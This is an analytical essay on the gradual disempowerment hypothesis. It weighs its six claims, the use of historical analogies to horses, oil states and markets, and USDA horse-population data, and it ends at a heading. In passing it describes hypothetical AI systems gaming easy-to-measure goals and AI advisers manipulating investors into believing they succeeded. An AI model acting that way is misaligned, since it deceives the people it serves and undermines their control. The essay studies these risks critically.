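# Historical and Economic Analogies as Evidence for Gradual Disempowerment

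## The gradual disempowerment argument and the evidence it rests on

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over, task by task, the work and judgement that people now supply. In the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, a powerful system deceives its developers and quickly seizes control. Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seek power. Companies, governments and individuals hand over tasks because a machine does them better or more cheaply, and people lose the influence that came with doing them.

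*Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025, gave the hypothesis its name and the form in which people now discuss it. Its six authors are Jan Kulveit (Charles University, Prague), Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud (University of Toronto). A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic venues. Both papers present arguments rather than experiments, and nobody has yet observed the loss of influence they describe, so much depends on what kind of support each step has.

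### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six numbered claims. The first is that large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are "fairly aligned" at present. In AI research, a system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intend; here, an institution is aligned if it broadly rewards and produces outcomes that people want. This alignment is only rough. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, weighs wars and pollution against the growth of population, wealth and lifespans, and concludes that institutions have served people on net. Kulveit and colleagues add that this alignment is not automatic.

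The second claim is that two channels keep institutions serving people's interests. The explicit channel is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The implicit channel is the economy's need for human labor and thinking, which requires keeping people alive, trained and reasonably willing to work. For example, a ruler who has no concern for the public but depends on taxes from wages still has a reason to build schools and control epidemics, even if no citizen asks for either.

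The dependence premise is that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues state a weaker and a stronger version. In their numbered claim, dependence is one of two things that keep institutions aligned with people, alongside choices such as votes and purchases. In their executive summary, dependence is decisive: the alignment of institutions "has been stable only because of the necessity of human participation". The difference matters because if votes and purchases could keep institutions aligned on their own, a fully automated economy might continue to serve its citizens.

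The third claim, that both channels weaken as institutions rely less on human labor and cognition, is meant to rule that out. This is true almost by definition for the implicit channel, but the explicit one requires another step of reasoning. Consumers steer firms by spending, and most people get the money they spend by working. Citizens may keep the vote, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure they are represented.

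The fourth claim is that AI may worsen faults that institutions already have. Where an economy rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did, and so increase the harm. 80,000 Hours describes media companies using AI to make ever more addictive content, which changes what audiences want and may later be used for political persuasion.

The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend part of the profit on lobbying and publicity that make further replacement easier, which raises its profits again. *Gradual Disempowerment* also uses this claim to answer the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. People would use state power and public attitudes to do so, but the same companies put pressure on both.

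The sixth claim is that if several systems drift away from human interests together, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and, in the extreme case, unable to sustain themselves. Kulveit and colleagues class this as an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

80,000 Hours describes how the process might look to people living through it. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, and a politician takes on AI advisers and wins. Competitors copy them, and nobody feels disempowered at this stage. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better business strategy. Officials find they do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. The first signs then appear that the systems are pursuing measures of success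 that no longer match what is good for people.

That story depends on two further premises, neither of which has a number in the paper. The first is a forecast that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every function, from paid labor and decision-making to art and companionship. The second is that those who resist the pressure to cut people out will eventually lose their place to those who give in. Without the second premise, the board in the example could keep its human strategy and merely earn somewhat less.

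### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Claim six covers both relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs such as food and shelter.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or disable civilization, describes relative disempowerment, in which humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful say in where civilization goes. This differs from ordinary delegation because the loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Shareholders who leave decisions to a manager have little influence on a given day, but they can dismiss the manager. Low influence at one moment, including when people delegate heavily to AI, is therefore weak evidence of permanent disempowerment.

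Some people would not regard relative disempowerment as a disaster. 80,000 Hours concedes that certain versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems manage society and people flourish. A bolder defence is based on an analogy with individuals today. Each of us is helpless against the rest of humanity combined, but we live in reasonable safety because the law protects us. Perhaps the law could still protect everyone in this way if AI systems collectively outmatched humanity.

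The dependence premise, if true, undercuts this defence. If states protect people because they need them, that protection will end when the need does, and relative disempowerment will lead to absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that human flourishing requires substantial resources globally, so institutions indifferent to people could gain by spending less on them. If the premise is false, people could remain comfortable and secure for a very long time despite having little influence.

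### Where the idea came from

Most parts of the argument existed before 2025. The first half of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes what he called "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at achieving goals that are easy to measure over short periods and much less useful for other goals. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising someone's paper wealth is easier than increasing their real control over resources. As automated optimization grows stronger, the measures become less reliable guides to the goals they stood for. In this scenario, police forces drive down complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they succeeded.

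Christiano also anticipated resistance. He thought there might be populist pushes for reform, mostly badly aimed, and that some states might slow AI development but would then fall behind economically and militarily. People would be getting richer for a while, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano's essay describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems do what their operators intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that success at this would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

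Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell supplied the economic picture in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. Their "production web" is a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another until the network can run with no input from anyone outside it. Competitive pressure to produce is enough to drive this process, even if no company is malicious. A strong objection to stories of this type is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders could also automate fully, join the network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. It would not need to use its resources against its owners' interests, and competition would not force it out. Answering this objection requires showing that serving people faithfully puts a company at a disadvantage large enough for rivals to exploit.

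The third forerunner is a philosophical paper, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which separates decisive risks, which arrive as one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The smaller harms are those usually classed as AI ethics issues: manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in the collapse of society, whereas in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, institutions may work extremely well but no longer serve people.

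Several writers have reached similar conclusions, but their agreement is only slight evidence that the conclusions are correct. The writers rely on overlapping assumptions about competition and imperfect measures of success, and none of them had an example of the whole process to examine.

### What supports each claim

The claims have very different kinds of support. Some are close to definitions, some follow from economic theory about incentives, and others rely on historical precedent. Current data are relevant to a few.

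| Claim | Kind of support | Precedent or data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions roughly serve people | Definition, plus the broad historical record | Growth in population, wealth and lifespans |
| 2. Votes, purchases and the need for people keep them doing so | Definition for votes and purchases; a causal claim for need | Oil-funded states; the history of how people won rights |
| 3. Less need for people weakens both channels | Theory of incentives, plus precedent | Oil-funded states; working horses |
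| 4. AI pursues existing bad incentives more effectively | Theory of imperfect measures | Present-day examples, such as addictive media |
| 5. Misalignment spreads between systems | Precedent | Corporate influence on politics and culture |
| 6. The result is lasting disempowerment | Inference from the other claims | None direct |
| Unnumbered: machines outcompete people almost everywhere | Forecast | Data on labor and delegation |
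| Unnumbered: competition removes those who keep people involved | Asserted as a general tendency | No specific case |

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent for governments that could live on taxes from AI. A rentier state lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, makes a stronger claim about such states. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and asserts that most people in states like these live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are both high-income countries. Both also have rulers with a great deal of power and citizens with little, so they illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

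The horse analogy comes mostly from outside the paper, from economists and essayists writing on the same subject. They use horses as the example of a worker that the economy stopped needing altogether. The analogy is relevant to claim three, and for readers who find it persuasive, it also illustrates where claim six might end.

*Gradual Disempowerment* supports its fifth claim, that misalignment can spread between systems, with a documented case. It cites the tobacco industry, whose economic weight gave it influence over politics and culture, though as an analogy and not as a precedent for AI (EconoTimes, *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, 2026). This claim is probably the least contested of the six, since many industries have lobbied.

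The claim about competition has the weakest support relative to how much the argument depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues assert that those who keep people involved will tend to lose out, but cite no measured case of a firm or state losing its place because it kept human control. Economic theory makes this tendency plausible where human involvement is costly and adds nothing that customers or regulators value, but how often those conditions hold is an empirical question.

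Current data bear mainly on the forecast that machines will outcompete people, which *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking by measuring AI's share in output and decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that trouble could begin at an intermediate stage, since people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI systems. If those teams outperform people working alone, and their work reflects values that differ systematically from those of unaided people, economically and culturally important work would drift from human values while humans still formally did it. This is a reason to monitor the quality of delegation to AI as well as the number of jobs.

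### The absence nobody has seen

In the second claim, Kulveit and colleagues write that the importance of implicit alignment is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". That statement determines how much the precedents have to prove.

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers this as a reason people overlook the implicit channel. The explanation is fair, but it also implies a limit to the evidence. Every society on record has depended on human work, including all those in which people voted or bought things freely. Because the two channels have never been fully separated, history cannot directly show how much each contributed, or whether the explicit one would survive alone. The word "only" in the executive summary assumes an answer to these questions.

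The historical record shows that a society's dependence on human labor is not enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention seized property, revoked rights and genocide, all of which happened in societies that ran on human labor. They respond that dependence still limited how bad things could get, because people kept some influence and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This thesis is more modest and more believable than the one in the executive summary, although "eventually" could mean several generations and is hard to test.

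How much states have depended on their people has varied a good deal, however, so history offers some evidence about the premise. Some governments have needed their citizens' taxes much less than others, and at certain times states have needed more soldiers or skilled workers than before. If the premise is right, the treatment of ordinary people should have followed these differences at least loosely, after allowing for other factors. These cases cannot show what happens when the need for people falls to zero, since even an oil state still employs soldiers and clerks. The need for horses did fall almost to zero, but horses had no votes or property, so their case cannot show whether these would have helped.

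### How the argument stands in late 2026

The hypothesis reached a general audience in October 2026 through Shaun Raviv's report for CBS News, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). In it, researchers urged preparation now, and one called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Landymore (2026) covered the story the next day in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, quoting Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates robots in the workplace. Gradual disempowerment tops Chooi's list of worries, and Chooi told CBS that many people feel powerless because a solution would take a society-wide effort. EconoTimes was more sober, stressing that the 2025 paper presents a scenario, with no evidence of a society-wide loss of control and no probability or timetable.

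Specialists disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, treats it as a useful way of looking at two older worries, misaligned AI and the concentration of power in a few human hands. Its test for a separate risk is demanding. A version of the story must leave all humans disempowered, not just most, without relying crucially on misalignment, and must be about as plausible as a power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. The critique finds no such version, though it accepts that an intermediate case, with partly misaligned systems that do not seek power, is distinct and worth some thought. The historical precedents partly support this objection, since citizens lose influence when a government is funded by oil, but rulers keep theirs. For everyone to be disempowered, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, competition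 must also constrain rulers and owners, and that premise has the least evidence behind it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear for a bank cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of disempowerment could likewise set off mobilization and conflict well before disempowerment occurred, and the process might then branch or reverse. The objection is somewhat overstated, because the 2025 paper does consider resistance and argues that economic pressure would wear it down. But the paper doesn't estimate the strength of either force, and Jedlička is right that organized opposition and political choice have helped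 shape the course of many technologies.

Estimates of the danger vary widely, even among people who take it seriously. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and lists reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI might help people handle the problem. In August 2025, Duvenaud put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. That figure covers every route to that outcome, so it is not an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone.

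## How much support an analogy can give

The case for gradual disempowerment includes analogies to horses, oil states and competitive markets. An argument from analogy compares a source case, which people know something about, with a target case, which they want to know about. The arguer lists features that the two cases share, then concludes that the target also has some further feature of the source, or something close to it. In the horse analogy, the source is the working horse after the arrival of engines, the target is people living with advanced AI, and the further feature is the loss of a place in the economy.

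An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha's book on analogy, Easwaran observes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people typically use them in areas they do not yet understand well enough to make a stronger argument. An economy that no longer needs human work is such an area. Still, some analogies are much better than others, and philosophers have made some progress in explaining why.

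### Why counting similarities fails

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill later held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, which makes judging an analogy largely a matter of counting resemblances.

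*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the philosopher Peter Achinstein's example of a shared structure that doesn't support an inference. Among swans, the relation "has the same color as" has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this is no reason to think that congruent line segments do, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans flock. The number of similarities also depends on how finely someone describes the two cases, so an enthusiast can always find more similarities and a critic more differences.

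Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) offers a better approach, which sorts features into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share, such as horses and human workers both earning their keep by working. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as people's ability to vote and own property. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target, including the one the analogy is used to predict. Demand for horses collapsed, and whether demand for human work will do the same is part of the neutral analogy.

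Hesse then requires that, in the source case, the shared features be causally connected to the projected one. In a passage that Norton reproduces in *Analogy* (2011), Hesse asks when the presence of people on the earth would be a reason to expect people on the moon. The argument is strong if the features the two bodies share help explain why there are people on the earth. It is weak or invalid if the features found only on the moon tend to prevent people from living there. One such feature, such as the lack of air, can therefore defeat the argument however many features the two bodies share.

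Sometimes a closer resemblance weakens an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the Antarctic microbes are a better reason to expect life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than today.

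Bartha's 2010 book keeps Hesse's emphasis on connections within the source case but doesn't require them to be causal. An analogy needs a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. The connection can be a reliable correlation. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. His next sentence was "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run a corresponding experiment on a civilization, and there are too few historical cases to establish a reliable correlation, so arguments about disempowerment need to meet Hesse's stricter requirement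 of a causal connection.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) that each inference is justified by a particular fact about the world that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew and merged with the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops. The inference was justified because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on the moon just as it does on the earth. The earth was only a convenient illustration, and a face turning towards a lantern would have done as well. Depressions on the moon also look like seas, but they hold no water. The analogy fails there because no fact about water covers both bodies as the fact about light does.

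General warnings against weak analogies would not have helped the scientists who treated heat as a fluid, because their analogy seemed strong. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows, and experiments did not show until the mid-nineteenth century that heat can be converted into work and is not conserved. Norton advises investigating the fact that licenses the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in many analogies this fact is unclear, or is itself what the analogy is supposed to establish. This objection applies to gradual disempowerment, because the fact that would license an inference from oil states to automated ones is roughly the dependence premise, which is in dispute.

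### Four questions for a precedent

These philosophers disagree about whether a theory of analogy is possible, but their accounts suggest much the same practical test, which has four questions.

1. Is the source case correctly described?
2. What mechanism produced its outcome?
3. Does that mechanism operate in the target case?
4. Which known differences would block it there?

First, an analogy needs accurate facts, and checking them is easy to skip when the story is familiar. The claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is false, so an analogy based on it fails before it is applied to AI. Second, the analogy needs to explain why one event led to another. Engines arrived and horses disappeared from the streets, but an argument about people needs to identify which features of horses, engines and the horses' owners caused that outcome.

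The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns a world that does not exist yet. The Stanford entry remarks that the presentation of an analogy is always partisan, since advocates highlight similarities and critics play up differences. The fourth question limits the debate to differences that matter. For example, people are more intelligent than horses, but this is relevant only if their intelligence would keep them employable or help them protect themselves in other ways.

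A precedent that satisfies all four questions may still establish little. Calling a hypothesis plausible can mean that it has a certain probability or only that it deserves investigation, and many respectable analogies are meant to show only that a hypothesis deserves investigation. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts.

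### Adding up several precedents

Several modest precedents might together make a strong case, depending on how independent they are of one another. Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Under the theorem, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

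Everyone in the debate already knows that engines replaced horses, so it is unclear what new evidence the analogy supplies. Some philosophers conclude that analogies can only help set the starting probability of a hypothesis. Another approach is to imagine someone who starts out knowing none of these precedents and learns of them one at a time.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that this person starts with a 5 percent probability for gradual disempowerment (odds of 1 to 19) and that each of three precedents has a likelihood ratio of 2.

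| How the three precedents are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Resulting odds | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| Two restate one premise, the third is independent | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| All three restate one premise | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |

The historical records behind the horse, oil and market cases are almost entirely independent. An error in an old count of farm horses would not affect anyone's figures for oil revenue. As arguments, the horse and oil cases overlap because both support the dependence premise, but they are not complete duplicates. Someone could accept that farmers stop feeding animals they no longer need, doubt that governments treat citizens that way, and still learn something from the oil states. The market case supports a different premise, that competition removes those who keep people involved.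 The middle row is therefore the closest of the three.

Even the middle row may overstate the support, because it treats the market case as further evidence for the same conclusion. The hypothesis in "Gradual Disempowerment" requires both premises to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the less probable premise. If there were only a 10 percent chance that competition removes human involvement on the scale the paper describes, the hypothesis could be at most 10 percent likely, however strong the evidence from horses and oil states.

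All three precedents also depend on the assumption that patterns from a world in which people did the thinking will carry over to one in which AI does much of it. Physicists face a similar problem with Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should emit but that is out of reach of observation. Some physicists look for its counterpart in laboratory systems that obey similar equations. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, prove that such experiments can support the existence of Hawking radiation in black holes. Their proof relies on a "universality argument", a reason to think the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. They also find that the support levels off as physicists add further kinds of laboratory system. A critical reply, *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), stresses that universality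 arguments are supposed to provide the link between the laboratory and the black hole, so the experiments are relevant only to the extent that those arguments are sound.

Extending the example shows this levelling off. Suppose there is an even chance that lessons from the past carry over to AI, that studying more precedents does not change this chance, and that the probability stays at 5 percent if they do not carry over. The 17 percent in the middle row then falls to about 11 percent, and even unlimited independent precedents could not raise it above 52.5 percent. Raising it further requires evidence about AI and the institutions that use it. The physicists are also better placed than anyone arguing from history, because their models of the laboratory systems match their models of black holes exactly.

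A likelihood ratio of 2 is also reasonable only if the writer collected the precedents fairly. A writer who searches history for societies or animals that lost out when others stopped needing them will find some whether or not the hypothesis is true. The cases that fit badly have to count too, with ratios below 1, and a precedent with a ratio of one half cancels one with a ratio of 2.

### Horses or farm workers

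Choosing which precedents to collect is a version of the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons is in one group with a high risk of heart disease, smokers, and another with a low risk, marathon runners, and the statistics for each group do not settle which to use. People facing advanced AI also belong to several classes. As workers whom machines can replace, they resemble horses, which lost nearly all their economic role. They also resemble farm workers in industrializing countries, most of whom eventually found other, better-paid jobs, or had children who did. The class of all labor-saving technologies so far contains no example of people in general being permanently disempowered.

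The four questions help here because they focus on why the outcomes differed. Farm workers could learn jobs that the machines of their day could not do, while horses had little to offer apart from muscle power. Which of the two is the better comparison for people therefore depends on whether AI will leave enough work that people can do better or more cheaply. The forecast about this is one of the argument's unnumbered premises, described earlier.

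The horse analogy cannot be evidence for the forecast, because someone has to find the forecast believable before horses become a better comparison than farm workers. At most, the analogy supports a claim about what happens to workers if nobody needs them. A person who is unsure of the forecast should give both comparisons some weight and adjust the weights as evidence about AI and jobs comes in.

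### How analogies have misled decision makers

People seldom weigh one class against another, and much of the evidence about this comes from foreign policy. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that American leaders used analogies to think through their decisions on Vietnam in 1965, not just to justify them afterwards. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) describes a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote while considering whether to intervene on a large scale: "To give in = another Munich." Johnson meant the 1938 agreement in which Britain accepted Hitler's demands on part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him.

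Khong reports that specialists have generally found that historical analogies mislead policymakers, because focusing on similarities hides crucial differences. The lesson of Munich also depends on the untestable assumption that a firmer stand in 1938 would have stopped Hitler. Johnson therefore relied on a disputed account of Munich as well as a doubtful resemblance to it.

The historian Ernest May reached a similar conclusion in 1973. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports his finding that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it is relevant. Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* reports that May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later advised policymakers to look for the crucial differences between past and present as well as the similarities. Their advice is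 close to the fourth question.

This literature probably overstates how badly analogies perform. Most of it consists of case studies of crises, and disastrous decisions attract more study than sound ones. It also rarely compares leaders' decisions with what they would have decided had they ignored history. These studies are better evidence of how analogies go wrong than of how often they do.

The evidence that analogies persuade is firmer. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments in which 4,444 participants in the United States read foreign policy scenarios where a president either did or did not justify a decision with a historical analogy. The analogy increased the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points on average. It worked better than an appeal to gut feeling and about as well as other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. The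 effect may differ for arguments about AI, but it is one reason to give little weight to how convincing people find the comparison with horses. That comparison is vivid and comes to mind easily, and the same qualities made the Munich analogy attractive.

### Arguing from precedent when AI is new

Supporters of the hypothesis seem to use history as evidence while denying that it applies to AI. To the objection that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare overall, Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies made people more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. AI could therefore disrupt the economy "in a way that no previous technology has". But they also cite oil states and the eventual collapse of systems that failed their people, and other supporters cite the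 replacement of horses by machines.

A critic can argue that if AI is unlike every earlier technology, we can learn little about it from engines and oil wells. If AI is similar enough for those cases to be relevant, the critic can answer that all the technologies that left people better off are relevant too, and that there are far more of them.

The best reply is that the precedents support the mechanism, and AI differs only in scale. If governments that need their citizens' taxes less also tend to listen to them less, that would be evidence about how governments respond to need, whatever caused the need to change. On this account, AI could reduce the need much further, and in every country at once. The reply also explains why the case of farm workers is weaker evidence. Machinery ended the need for most farm labor, but human labor in general was still needed, so the mechanism was never triggered.

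This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the mechanism will behave the same way at the new scale. Engineers met this problem with the Reynolds analogy, which Norton also discusses. Friction slows a fluid in a pipe by a process much like the one that carries heat out of it, so engineers hoped to calculate heat loss, which is hard to measure, from friction, which is easy to measure. Measurements showed that the rule works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for any fluid that flows smoothly. Engineers could not have found these limits by inspecting the similarities between the two processes.

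Evidence about how states treat people they need somewhat less may not predict how states would treat people they barely need. Treatment might become much worse, because a state that neglected its people would no longer risk collapse. It might also improve, if full automation made a society so rich that supporting everyone cost its rulers almost nothing.

AI also differs from the precedents in more than scale. It can advise ministers, write the news and decide whom a company should hire, which neither oil nor engines could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior. These differences could make disempowerment more likely than the precedents imply, but horses and oil states provide no evidence that they would.

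## What happened to working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief was comparing workers to horses by 1966. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the economics of the comparison, notes that in 1910 farms, transport and even armies still depended on horses, despite decades of rapid technological progress, and that by 1960 none of them did. Leontief returned to the comparison in 1979 and 1983, predicting that people's role as the most important factor of production would shrink as the role of horses in farming had. Horses had stayed indispensable through successive waves of machinery before they were replaced, so the fact that workers had also stayed indispensable did not guarantee that they always would.

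The prediction then did badly for decades. US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since, median real wages have not fallen, and the essay reports that most economists scoff at the analogy. AI revived the analogy, and Lowenstein, in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, argues that neither trade nor competition between superintelligent AI systems is likely to protect people from calamity. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, responds to readers who had offered horses as a counterexample to the claim that human labor will keep its value.

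*Horses*, an essay Andy Jones posted in December 2025, concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Jones was one of the first researchers hired at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and first gave the essay as a five-minute talk. Jones writes that engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, with no effect on horses for the first 120 years, and that 90 percent of US horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

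Chess is Jones's second example. Computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. This example shows most clearly how steady progress can produce an abrupt change, because a modest shift in the gap greatly changes the expected result when two players are nearly equal. But Jones's numbers don't quite fit together, because under the standard formula, going from a 90 percent expected score to 10 percent takes about 760 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year.

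The third example comes from Jones's own work. In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. Claude became good enough to answer some of them that December, and six months later staff were getting 80 percent fewer questions. Jones estimates that Claude costs a thousandth as much as a researcher. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to get much less time.

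This is a real case of AI quickly taking over a task, but it covers one task at one company, and Jones notes that answering questions was only part of the job. By then, Claude was also answering 30,000 questions a month, while staff were answering roughly 3,200 fewer than before. Unless the number of new hires had risen sharply, about nine in ten of Claude's answers were to questions nobody would have asked a colleague. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a short commentary, describes the chart behind these figures, in which the line for human answers declines gradually while Claude's climbs steeply.

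### How fast the horses went

The best evidence on Jones's figure for horses comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which counted farm animals because farmers depended on them. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report by a USDA economist, gives the size of the herd from 1920 to 1958. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), the standard economic history this report uses, estimates how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

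| Year | Horses and mules on farms, from Csorba | Average yearly fall since the row above | Tractors' share of farm horsepower, from Olmstead and Rhode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.7 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 0.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 0.7 million | 88% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 0.6 million | 97% (1960) |

Between 1930 and 1950 the herd fell by 59 percent, not 90 percent. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007) gives slightly different counts, 18.9 million and 7.6 million, a fall of 60 percent. The 7.6 million figure matches the 1950 count in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 farm census.

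Jones's chart shows horses per person, which fell faster than the number of horses because the population was growing. The United States had about 123 million people in 1930 and 151 million in 1950, so on Kilby's counts horses per person fell by 67 percent, still well short of the claimed decline. The animals' share of farm horsepower fell by about four-fifths, from 60 percent to 12 percent, which is also less than claimed.

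Jones also writes that 93 percent of the 25 million horses alive in 1920 had gone "not very long after". That percentage is right for the fall in horses per person from 1920 to 1960. The other figure most likely compresses a decline of about four decades into two. Horses per person did fall by nearly nine-tenths, but this took from 1920 until about 1955.

In absolute numbers, the decline was fairly steady, with farms losing between 500,000 and 700,000 animals a year in every period in the table. The percentage decline grew from 44 percent over the two decades to 1940 to 57 percent in the eight years after 1950, mainly because the herd was shrinking while annual losses stayed similar.

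The number of horses in towns and mines fell much faster. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million animals off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925. That is a fall of 89 percent in 15 years, faster than any decline Jones describes. The 1925 figure is a government economist's estimate, and such a steep drop in five years is somewhat suspicious, but the land used to feed these animals also shrank, from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930. The decline was probably faster in towns because much of the work there was hauling, which trucks could take over entirely. However, only about one working animal in eight was kept off farms in 1910, so the national total hardly shows this collapse.

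The number of horses grew during the long quiet period before 1920, so Jones's description of that period is not quite right either. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives 4.3 million horses on US farms in 1850 and 18.3 million in 1900. In Britain, steam replaced horses at one task but created more work for them at others, which helps explain why it did them so little harm. The Liverpool and Manchester railway cut the coaches between those cities from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833, but passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

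Unlike the steam engine, the internal combustion engine could go almost anywhere a horse could. Jones's steady curve measures engine performance, but a more efficient steam engine could not have cultivated a cornfield or delivered coal to a house. Fifty years of growth in the number of horses was therefore weak evidence of what would happen when a more general machine arrived.

The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered without any renewed need for their work. Kilby puts the low point in the 1950s and favors an industry estimate of 9.2 million for 2003, about a third of the peak, though other surveys from around that time found far fewer. People keep nearly all of these horses for recreation and company.

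### Why farms kept both horses and tractors

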